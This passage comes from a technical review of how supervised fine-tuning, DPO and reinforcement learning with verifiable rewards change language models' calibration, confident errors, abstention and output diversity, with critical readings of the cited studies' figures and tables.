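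The confident answers gained during RLVR were the least reliable. Confident correct answers rose by about 740 in that stage, and errors made up 24% of the net increase in confident answers, compared with 11% for SFT and 17% for DPO. One would expect this if each stage pushed the model's remaining, more doubtful answers above the cutoff.

Huang and colleagues describe the last stage in stronger terms, calling DPO and RLVR "massive accelerators" of confident errors and writing that RLVR steeply collapses first-token entropy. But RLVR reduced entropy the least of the three stages. They also conclude that confident errors are an intrinsic failure of unconstrained reward optimisation, but the largest proportional increase in these errors came from SFT, which optimises no reward. They explain the RLVR step by saying that right-or-wrong rewards penalise exploration, which is plausible, but they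 did not test it.

The small change in confidence during RLVR may also be particular to Tulu 3. Its RLVR prompts covered maths and instruction constraints, so any change on trivia is a side effect. The stage also used a KL penalty, whereas many later recipes dropped the penalty and trained for much longer. Longer RLVR training without the penalty might have changed confidence more.

### Gaps and contradictions in the figures

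A difference of 231 errors on identical questions is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but it comes from one training run of one 8B model, and another run might have given a different result. Huang and colleagues report neither overall accuracy nor expected calibration error for the four checkpoints, so the evidence on calibration is limited to answers with confidence above 0.95. A fixed cutoff can also exaggerate small changes. If confidence in a wrong answer moves from 0.94 to 0.96, the answer counts as a new high-confidence error, although the model's confidence has barely risen.

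First-token entropy has a different weakness, because it includes uncertainty about how to begin a reply as well as about the fact itself. Part of its fall during SFT may have occurred only because the model learned to start with a name.

The paper's tables give different counts of high-confidence errors for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B: 38 in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown by question set and 63 in the stage comparison. The increase from base to final model is therefore about 14-fold, 22-fold or 37-fold, depending on the starting figure. The discrepancy does not affect the increases during DPO and RLVR. If the base count is 23, SFT added 235 errors, slightly more than RLVR.

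There is a more serious discrepancy between the two tables in accuracy. In the main comparison, accuracy falls from 55.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 45.6% for Meta's own instruct version. The breakdown by question set implies a rise from about 39% to 51%. Expected calibration error is higher for the instruct version in both tables, and in the main one it rises from 0.018 to 0.262. If accuracy did fall by about ten points, that alone could account for a good part of the increase in calibration error.

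### Weights or chat templates?

Assistants normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Huang and colleagues removed the template from three instruct models, none of them Tulu 3, to test whether it causes the extra confidence. The table gives the number of high-confidence errors.

| | Base model | Instruct model with template | Instruct model without template |
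|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the rise, but removing the template eliminated most of it in two of the three instruct models. The reduction was 85% for Llama, 66% for Qwen and 49% for Mistral. The weights clearly matter too, since all three models remained well above their base models without the template.

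The comparison is also flawed because the base models saw an instruction and two worked examples before each question, while the instruct models without a template saw only the question. The missing examples may explain some of the remaining difference, since Kim and Kang found that preceding text can substantially change a model's confidence in a fixed answer.

### Can anything filter out the confident errors?

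When Huang and colleagues sampled the instruct models again at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the confident errors came back unchanged, so repeated sampling would not expose them. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, about chance, in instruct models.

They also tried several remedies on Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint, using equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. A vote among five samples removed 4.6% of the errors and kept 98.6% of the correct answers. An instruction to write "I do not know" when unsure removed 18.3% and kept 92.0%. Asking the model to review its answer removed 99.5% of the errors but kept only 1.9% of the correct answers.

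Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Mistral 7B to separate confident correct answers from confident errors. Near the last layer, the classifiers' AUROC was 0.81 for the base model and 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. So although DPO raised the model's confidence in its outputs, it did not erase the internal differences between right and wrong answers.

### A ceiling on the DPO margin

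Huang and colleagues blame much of the problem on the DPO loss, which always falls a little further when the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. Writing Δ for the first logarithm in the standard loss minus the second, they replace −ln σ(βΔ) with

−ln σ(min(βΔ, M)), where M = M₀ × exp(−γ × H ÷ ln V)

H is the reference model's entropy at the first token, V is the vocabulary size, and M₀ and γ are constants, set to 3.8 and 1 in the main experiments. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling M, the pair has no further effect on training. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is less certain. With Mistral's 32,768-token vocabulary, it falls from 3.8 at zero entropy to 3.1 at an entropy of 2.

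After one pass through the 3,000 training pairs, Mistral 7B made slightly fewer high-confidence errors with bounded DPO (1,591) than with standard DPO (1,630). Standard DPO slows down by itself, since its gradient on the gap has fallen to about 4% of its initial strength by βΔ = 3.8. The difference grew with more training. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 high-confidence errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with bounded DPO, which is 35% fewer. Accuracy was 43.8% with standard DPO and 47.6% with bounded DPO.

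The 35% figure therefore depends on a baseline that had been trained far too long. Calibration also got worse under the bounded loss, with expected calibration error rising from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten. Standard DPO had an error of 0.282 after one pass and 0.410 after ten, so stopping early would have helped calibration more than the ceiling did. In a smaller test on Tulu 3, two passes produced 94 high-confidence errors with the ceiling and 132 without it. The ceiling can't be applied directly to RLVR because it acts on preference pairs, which RLVR doesn't use.

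### Questions that have no answer

Huang and colleagues' prompts asked for only a name, which left the models little room to express doubt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise when they should not answer directly. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark also covers false premises, unsolved problems and matters of opinion. A response counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem. The table gives abstention recall (the share of questions that call for abstention on which the model abstained) and accuracy on the questions that do have answers.

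| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, abstention recall | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Tulu 3 8B, accuracy | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Tulu 3 70B, abstention recall | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Tulu 3 70B, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise that RLVR degrades abstention. A decline is consistent with the argument that a right-or-wrong reward never favours abstaining, but the losses are only two points at 8B and one at 70B. Differences this small could be noise, because they sampled each model's answers with a single random seed and the language model judging the answers agreed with human labels 88% of the time. DPO's gain of ten points at both sizes is much larger. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's material, because Tulu 3's post-training data include the training split of CoCoNot, one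 of the benchmark's sources.

DPO therefore made the 8B model both more likely to abstain and more confident in its wrong answers. Abstaining is a learned response to questions that look defective, and it can improve while the model's token probabilities become less reliable. Abstention also improved unevenly. On questions with missing context, like the prednisone example, the 8B model's abstention rate dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contain few such prompts.

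Models trained to reason at length did much worse. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had a recall of 0.46, compared with 0.66 for the instruct model it was built on. s1.1 32B had a recall of 0.43, compared with 0.71 for its instruct model. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave definite final answers. However, both models learned by imitating the reasoning of a stronger model, so these drops are not direct evidence about RLVR.

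### Can readers spot the wrong answers?

A reader who can't see token probabilities has to judge an answer from its explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well explanations support that judgement at the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, three language models each judged whether the answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the explanation.

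The explanation score divides the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. It averages the raters' accuracy with the explanation over the four groups, so a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5. The models' accuracy on the questions rose greatly during post-training, by up to 56 points on GSM8K for Tulu 3.1, but the explanation score changed little. On GSM8K, it peaked after SFT and fell after DPO.

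The fall came from wrong answers. When raters had accepted a wrong answer without an explanation, seeing the explanation led them to notice the error 72% of the time at the SFT checkpoint and 60% after DPO. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes faulty explanations more fluent and so more convincing. Question difficulty could also explain the fall. The DPO model solves more problems, so its remaining errors are on harder ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot whatever the style. Comparing only questions that both checkpoints got wrong would help separate the two possible causes.

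The raters are also an imperfect substitute for people. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition maths problems and found moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

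## What do controlled training experiments show about calibration?

In experiments that measured a model before and after plain RLVR, its confidence stayed about the same or rose. Expected calibration error (ECE) still fell in most of these experiments, because accuracy rose too. ECE rose mainly on tasks outside the training data, where accuracy improved little. How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones changed in no consistent direction. The main contrary evidence is that models that reason at length often state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary assistants.

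### Why ECE fell on one task and rose on others

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, using GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. The model stated its confidence only in testing, when the prompt asked for it.

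Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, which covered trivia, science, common sense and maths, accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%) and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives average confidence. This sum rose from 0.93 before training to 1.00 after it, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, so the trained model reported being certain almost every time. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which outweighed the rise of about 7 points in confidence and reduced ECE by 16 points. On the other datasets, accuracy rose by less than one point, so ECE grew by 6 points.

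RLVR raised expected calibration error (ECE) on the other datasets and lowered it on HotpotQA, although the model's stated confidence changed in the same way on all of them. A model that always claims certainty doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and 0.50 is chance. The model's AUROC was only 0.54 before training and 0.50 after, so RLVR removed little useful information.

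A second run, on 15,000 maths problems, gave a similar result. On three maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26. On five datasets from other subjects, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but ECE also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49.

The prompt also affected calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the HotpotQA-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, its ECE on the six other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's. The weights hadn't changed, so at least part of the harm depended on what the model wrote before stating its confidence. Answer-token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers fairly well, but their AUROC was only 0.52 for the maths-trained model on maths.

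### Which confidence rose in the maths experiment?

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO for about 120 steps, with the model's long "thinking" mode switched off. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained as an assistant, so the experiment measures the effect of further RLVR on such a model. They report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and that positive calibration error (PCE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

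These averages cannot come from the paper's formula, which multiplies all the token probabilities together. A 500-token solution would score 0.88 on that formula only if its tokens had a geometric mean probability of 0.9997. The appendix says only that the score aggregates token log-probabilities, so it is most likely a per-token average such as the geometric mean.

The small spread of the scores supports the reading that they are per-token averages over the whole solution. Their variance before training was 0.006, a standard deviation of about 0.08, and averages over hundreds of tokens tend to cluster this closely. The probabilities of short final answers would more likely be near 1, with some far below. If the score is a per-token average, the rise to 0.98 means that the whole solution became more predictable, which is only indirect evidence about confidence in the answer.

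Ma and colleagues attribute the PCE values of 0.312 and 0.362 to the 2024 AIME, but their results table gives 0.431 and 0.505 for that competition. The values they cite match the average over five maths benchmarks, using token probabilities. In the same table, PCE based on stated confidence fell. The two accuracy figures differ because the models answered a different prompt when stating a confidence.

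| Average over five maths benchmarks | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The claim that RLVR increased overconfidence therefore rests on one measure of confidence and one measure of error. Even this evidence is doubtful, because the reported figures are inconsistent. PCE counts only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE, yet after training PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. Average confidence also cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, yet the reported average after training is 0.98, while that sum is below 0.96 on all five benchmarks. The reported average must come from other answers or a different calculation.

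AUROC is the more reliable measure here because it does not depend on bins. It fell for both kinds of confidence, so both became worse at ranking correct maths answers above incorrect ones. After a separate training run on code, however, AUROC rose on all three coding benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. Training with a right-or-wrong reward therefore does not always harm ranking.

Ma and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with two other models. ECE fell on all five benchmarks for Qwen3-14B and on four of five for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

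### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Two groups compared RLVR with SFT on the same tasks. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied questions with a fixed set of options. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, or content moderation, where the model labels a text safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "A" or "Unsafe". The table shows accuracy and ECE for the 8B model. OpenBookQA and XSTest were not in the training data.

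| Dataset | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, including those with datasets not used in training. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of this to higher accuracy. The sum of accuracy and ECE supports this explanation, since it puts average confidence at 0.97 to 0.99 before GRPO and 0.98 to 1.00 afterwards. The models were overconfident both before and after GRPO.

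To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the models before training. Between 95% and 100% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in at least 92% of cases, and usually gave it a probability close to 1. This is direct evidence that the decision token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning.

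Some researchers conclude that RLVR cannot repair calibration because the model produces no calibrated samples to reinforce. But even if it did produce some, a reward based only on correctness would not score them higher for being calibrated.

The comparison with SFT is confounded because the SFT models gave their decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of SFT's advantage may therefore come from leaving out the reasoning. A fairer test would also fine-tune a model on written reasoning, or ask the GRPO model to answer directly.

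Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with SFT, GRPO or DPO on identical data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. For maths and trivia, the model answered, then judged whether its answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

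| Average over seven benchmarks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The results support this only for DPO's AUROC. GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged and lowered average ECE by 0.028, about as much as accuracy rose. Its effect on AUROC varied by task, with an increase from 0.829 to 0.869 on trivia and a decrease from 0.750 to 0.700 on news classification.

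SFT clearly did best, but the training data included the "is this answer correct?" questions, so SFT directly trained the probability that Xie and colleagues later measured. If 70% of a certain kind of answer are correct, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, while the average reward for the right verdict is highest when the model always says "Yes".

This difference matters when a system acts on a model's confidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search from 25.0% to 30.6% with the original model, and from 1.6% to 83.5% with the SFT model. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold had little effect.

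Xie and colleagues note that Qwen3 had already gone through GRPO before they obtained it, so their experiment shows the effect of further reinforcement learning. Without an earlier checkpoint to compare, they could not determine whether the first round caused the model's poor calibration.

### Predicting uncertain outcomes with GRPO

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of outcomes that, unlike the answer to a maths problem, can vary between attempts, such as the success of a laboratory experiment. A model that gives an event probability q receives a reward of ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Unlike the reward in plain RLVR, this is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability. Any systematic overconfidence must therefore come from the training algorithm.

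The first test used a toy model that chose among 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of event. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in a cell, with outcomes taken from real experiments. GRPO produced an ECE of 0.24 in the first test and 0.29 in the second. When GRPO did not divide by the group's standard deviation, ECE was 0.002 and 0.04, and PPO did about as well. The toy model trained with ordinary GRPO predicted 1% for every category whose true probability was below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Accuracy was almost the same under all the algorithms, because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls.

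To see how the division causes this, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average advantage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicting 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | |
| Reward for predicting 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | |
| Advantage of 0.9, no division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 0.9, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

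Without dividing by the standard deviation, the large penalty for a confident mistake outweighs the more frequent small gains, and training moves the model away from predicting 0.9. In a group of two, each reward lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the division makes the gain and the penalty equal in size. Training then favours 0.9 simply because the event happens more often than not. Larger groups weaken this bias but don't remove it. Bereket and Leskovec also found that it grows as the model's predictions become more extreme.

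This bias probably explains little of the overconfidence in ordinary RLVR. It arises when the same prompt has different outcomes on different occasions and the division rescales each occasion separately. In ordinary RLVR, each prompt has a fixed answer key, so the outcome never varies, and the reward does not depend on a stated probability.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, provide evidence that overconfidence does not require dividing by the standard deviation. They left out this step and trained models to give an answer and a confidence together. Of eight rewards compared for their effect on confidence, the one based on correctness alone made Qwen2.5-3B the most overconfident. Most of their tests on other models and datasets showed the same trend. Because they compared trained models with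 each other, we cannot tell from the ranking how much of the overconfidence was present before training.

One possible cause is that the stated confidence receives the same advantage as the rest of the answer. If high confidence accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones within a group, training will make the model more likely to state high confidence in general, even though the reward ignores it. This could not have happened in the HotpotQA experiment, where the model never stated a confidence during training.

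### The case that reasoning improves calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

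On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 0.042 with nearly the same accuracy. More than 80% of the instruct model's answers fell in the 85% or 95% confidence bins, while the reasoning model's answers were spread over a wider range. Greater accuracy cannot explain all such gains, because on another set of factual questions the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

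The published results contain an error, because the rows for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, match in every number. Leaving both out reduces the count to 21 of 24, which is still a strong result. But it also removes the cleanest comparison, the only pair in which the same weights answered with and without long reasoning.

Further experiments support the idea that the reasoning text improves the calibration of stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues cut off the reasoning at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. As more of the reasoning was kept, calibration mostly improved steadily for reasoning models, but not for ordinary ones. They then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked the model for a new answer and confidence level.

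| Reasoning given to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reflection on its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE the most, although accuracy hardly changed. A plausible explanation is that a model can use the answers it considered and rejected as evidence of uncertainty when it chooses a confidence level. Forcing the models to continue reasoning did not reliably improve calibration, so more text alone does not have this effect.

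Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues put three examples of this kind of reasoning in the prompt. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 with no change to its weights. Much of the calibration advantage of reasoning models can therefore come from how they write, regardless of which training method taught them to write that way.

R1-Distill-Qwen learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses, so its advantage over an ordinary assistant does not come from RLVR on its own weights. The study allows a closer comparison with OR1-Preview, which Skywork made by running reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-Qwen. After that step, ECE was slightly higher on both factual datasets (0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and 0.195 to 0.219 on the other), while AUROC rose by about 0.01 on each. This round of reinforcement learning therefore changed calibration very little,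 and most of the improvement over the ordinary assistant was already present before it.

### Measure, task or comparison model?

All three contribute to the disagreement, but the choice of comparison model matters most for the favourable results. Damani and colleagues tested one model before and after RLVR, while Yoon and colleagues compared finished models that differ in their data and in several stages of training. The findings are compatible, because RLVR might improve stated confidence indirectly if it teaches a model to reconsider its answers, but still make the model overconfident if its reasoning stays short. The RLVR model trained on HotpotQA wrote only 92 tokens per question on average, which leaves little room to explore alternatives, and its calibration improved when the prompt asked for an analysis.

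Whether ECE rises or falls depends largely on the task, because accuracy usually improves most on material similar to the training data. The meaning of the change also depends on how confidence is measured. In the maths experiment by Ma and colleagues, PCE rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence in the same trained model. For decision tokens, confidence was so close to 1 before training that it could hardly rise.

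None of these experiments measured sample agreement before and after RLVR, and the measures they did use are a poor substitute for it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that confidence varies widely even among answers with the same level of agreement. The evidence also comes mostly from Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters, and from much shorter training runs than those used to train leading reasoning models.

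The table summarises the before-and-after results for plain RLVR. A fall in ECE or a rise in AUROC is an improvement.

| Model | Task | Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | Falls, 0.53 → 0.37 | Falls, 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Same model | Six other datasets | Stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | Rises, 0.40 → 0.46 | Falls, 0.54 → 0.50 |
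| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on maths | Maths | Stated | 56.1% → 72.9% | Falls, 0.39 → 0.26 | Falls, 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Same model | Five other datasets | Stated | 47.8% → 52.5% | Rises, 0.45 → 0.49 | Little change, 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | Falls, 0.311 → 0.248 | Falls, 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | Falls, 0.435 → 0.372 | Falls, 0.609 → 0.532 |
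| Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA | Decision token | 80.5% → 83.8% | Falls, 0.168 → 0.148 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Seven benchmarks | Label or "Yes" probability | 78.2% → 80.6% | Falls, 0.163 → 0.135 | Little change, 0.806 → 0.809 |

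## Does RLVR make a model's outputs less varied?

Post-trained models give much less varied outputs than their base models, but most of the loss happens before RLVR. In open model families with published checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually removes the most variety, DPO often removes more, and the final reinforcement learning stage changes average variety little. RLVR has a clearer effect on the kind of problem the model is trained on. When researchers apply it alone to maths, repeated attempts converge on fewer final answers and fewer ways of reasoning, so agreement among samples becomes a weaker sign that an answer is right.

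### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks ranged from maths and code to summaries, stories and questions about contested values, and most had 500 prompts. For Think, they removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only the final response. The table shows the change in semantic diversity (the mean embedding distance between outputs) at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

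| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different outputs among the 16, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although a language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning removed only 1% of the base model's story diversity in Think and 4% in Instruct.

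By the end of training, Think's responses to the story prompts were more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. Their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while their lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The reinforcement learning stage itself, however, slightly lowered lexical diversity on nearly every task.

Think regained some semantic diversity during reinforcement learning, mostly on news summaries (11% of the base level), code, instruction following and general requests. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety left after SFT that further training could only add to it. The average gain was 4%, which could also be chance because there was only one training run per stage. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also used learned rewards for chat, so it was not pure RLVR.

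The grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K is the clear exception to the small average effect. In Instruct, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, far more than on any other task. Without GSM8K, Instruct's average loss during this stage would be about 2% instead of 5%. DPO had just raised diversity on GSM8K by 21%, so more than half of the drop reversed that increase.

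On GSM8K, the distance between correct solutions fell from 0.137 to 0.074, about as much as the distance between all solutions, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. The loss of diversity therefore did not come from eliminating wrong answers. This fits the earlier account, in which training favours whichever correct response is already common.

### What the comparison of Think and Instruct can show

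Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where diversity disappears. Think's SFT examples came from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A model that imitates two similar teachers would learn a narrow range of responses.

The comparison is confounded, however, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's −38 is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, the second of which restored some of the diversity lost in the first. That recovery may come from the broader data, the change to direct answers, or retraining itself. A cleaner test would fine-tune the base model separately on each dataset.

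DPO's larger effect in Instruct is also hard to attribute. Instruct had more diversity left to lose, and its preference data differed from Think's.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning causes the narrowing, by making the Think models skip it. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their summarization results contradict this. On Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning raised the distance between the final model's summaries from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The distance also roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. The summaries got much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from poor outputs. On most other tasks, skipping the reasoning changed diversity little, which supports their view that the narrowing there is a property of the weights.

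### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models' outputs may have stayed varied mainly because training had changed little about how they answered these prompts, so the result may not be strong evidence that RLVR preserves diversity. Most of these models performed much like the base model on the tests. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 49.8% to 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the base model and 93% for Think. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, five of the six solved fewer than 3% on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model.

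The sixth model, a code model from the Olmo 3.1 release that was trained for longer, solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems. The distance between its outputs was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411, so reinforcement learning can raise accuracy greatly without lowering overall diversity. Its correct programs were less varied than the base model's, though, with a distance of 0.071 compared with 0.123.

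Karouzos and colleagues also argue that the type of reward predicts how much variety a model keeps. The model trained on instruction constraints kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the shorter-trained code model kept 88%. They reason that pass-or-fail tests of code leave less room for variation. The longer-trained code model does not fit this explanation well, because it received more of the pass-or-fail reward but was more diverse than the shorter-trained one on all eight summary, instruction, story and values tasks.

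### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer?

A model can lose diversity by making fewer mistakes, since wrong answers often differ from right ones and from each other. Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between correct outputs alone on six tasks to separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in distance among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

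| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

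On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety came from failed programs, which few users would want. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, nearly all of it came from acceptable responses becoming more alike. In maths, roughly two thirds came from correct solutions becoming more alike. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares in their text (83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for maths). For MBPP, their text gives 38%, much lower than the 62% that their table implies.

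The split is only approximate. Measuring the distance between correct outputs requires at least two correct samples for a prompt, and the base model produces them on fewer prompts, probably the easier ones. The HumanEval figure is especially uncertain because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. The split also covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from reinforcement learning.

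### The same stages in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3

OLMo 2 7B shows a similar pattern on a different measure. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt from the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. They had a separate model, Qwen2.5-3B, predict each response given the other nine. Similar responses are easier to predict, so they get a lower diversity score. They multiplied this score by a measure of how plausible each response is on its own, so that gibberish does not count as diverse.

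| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (prompts with many good answers) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

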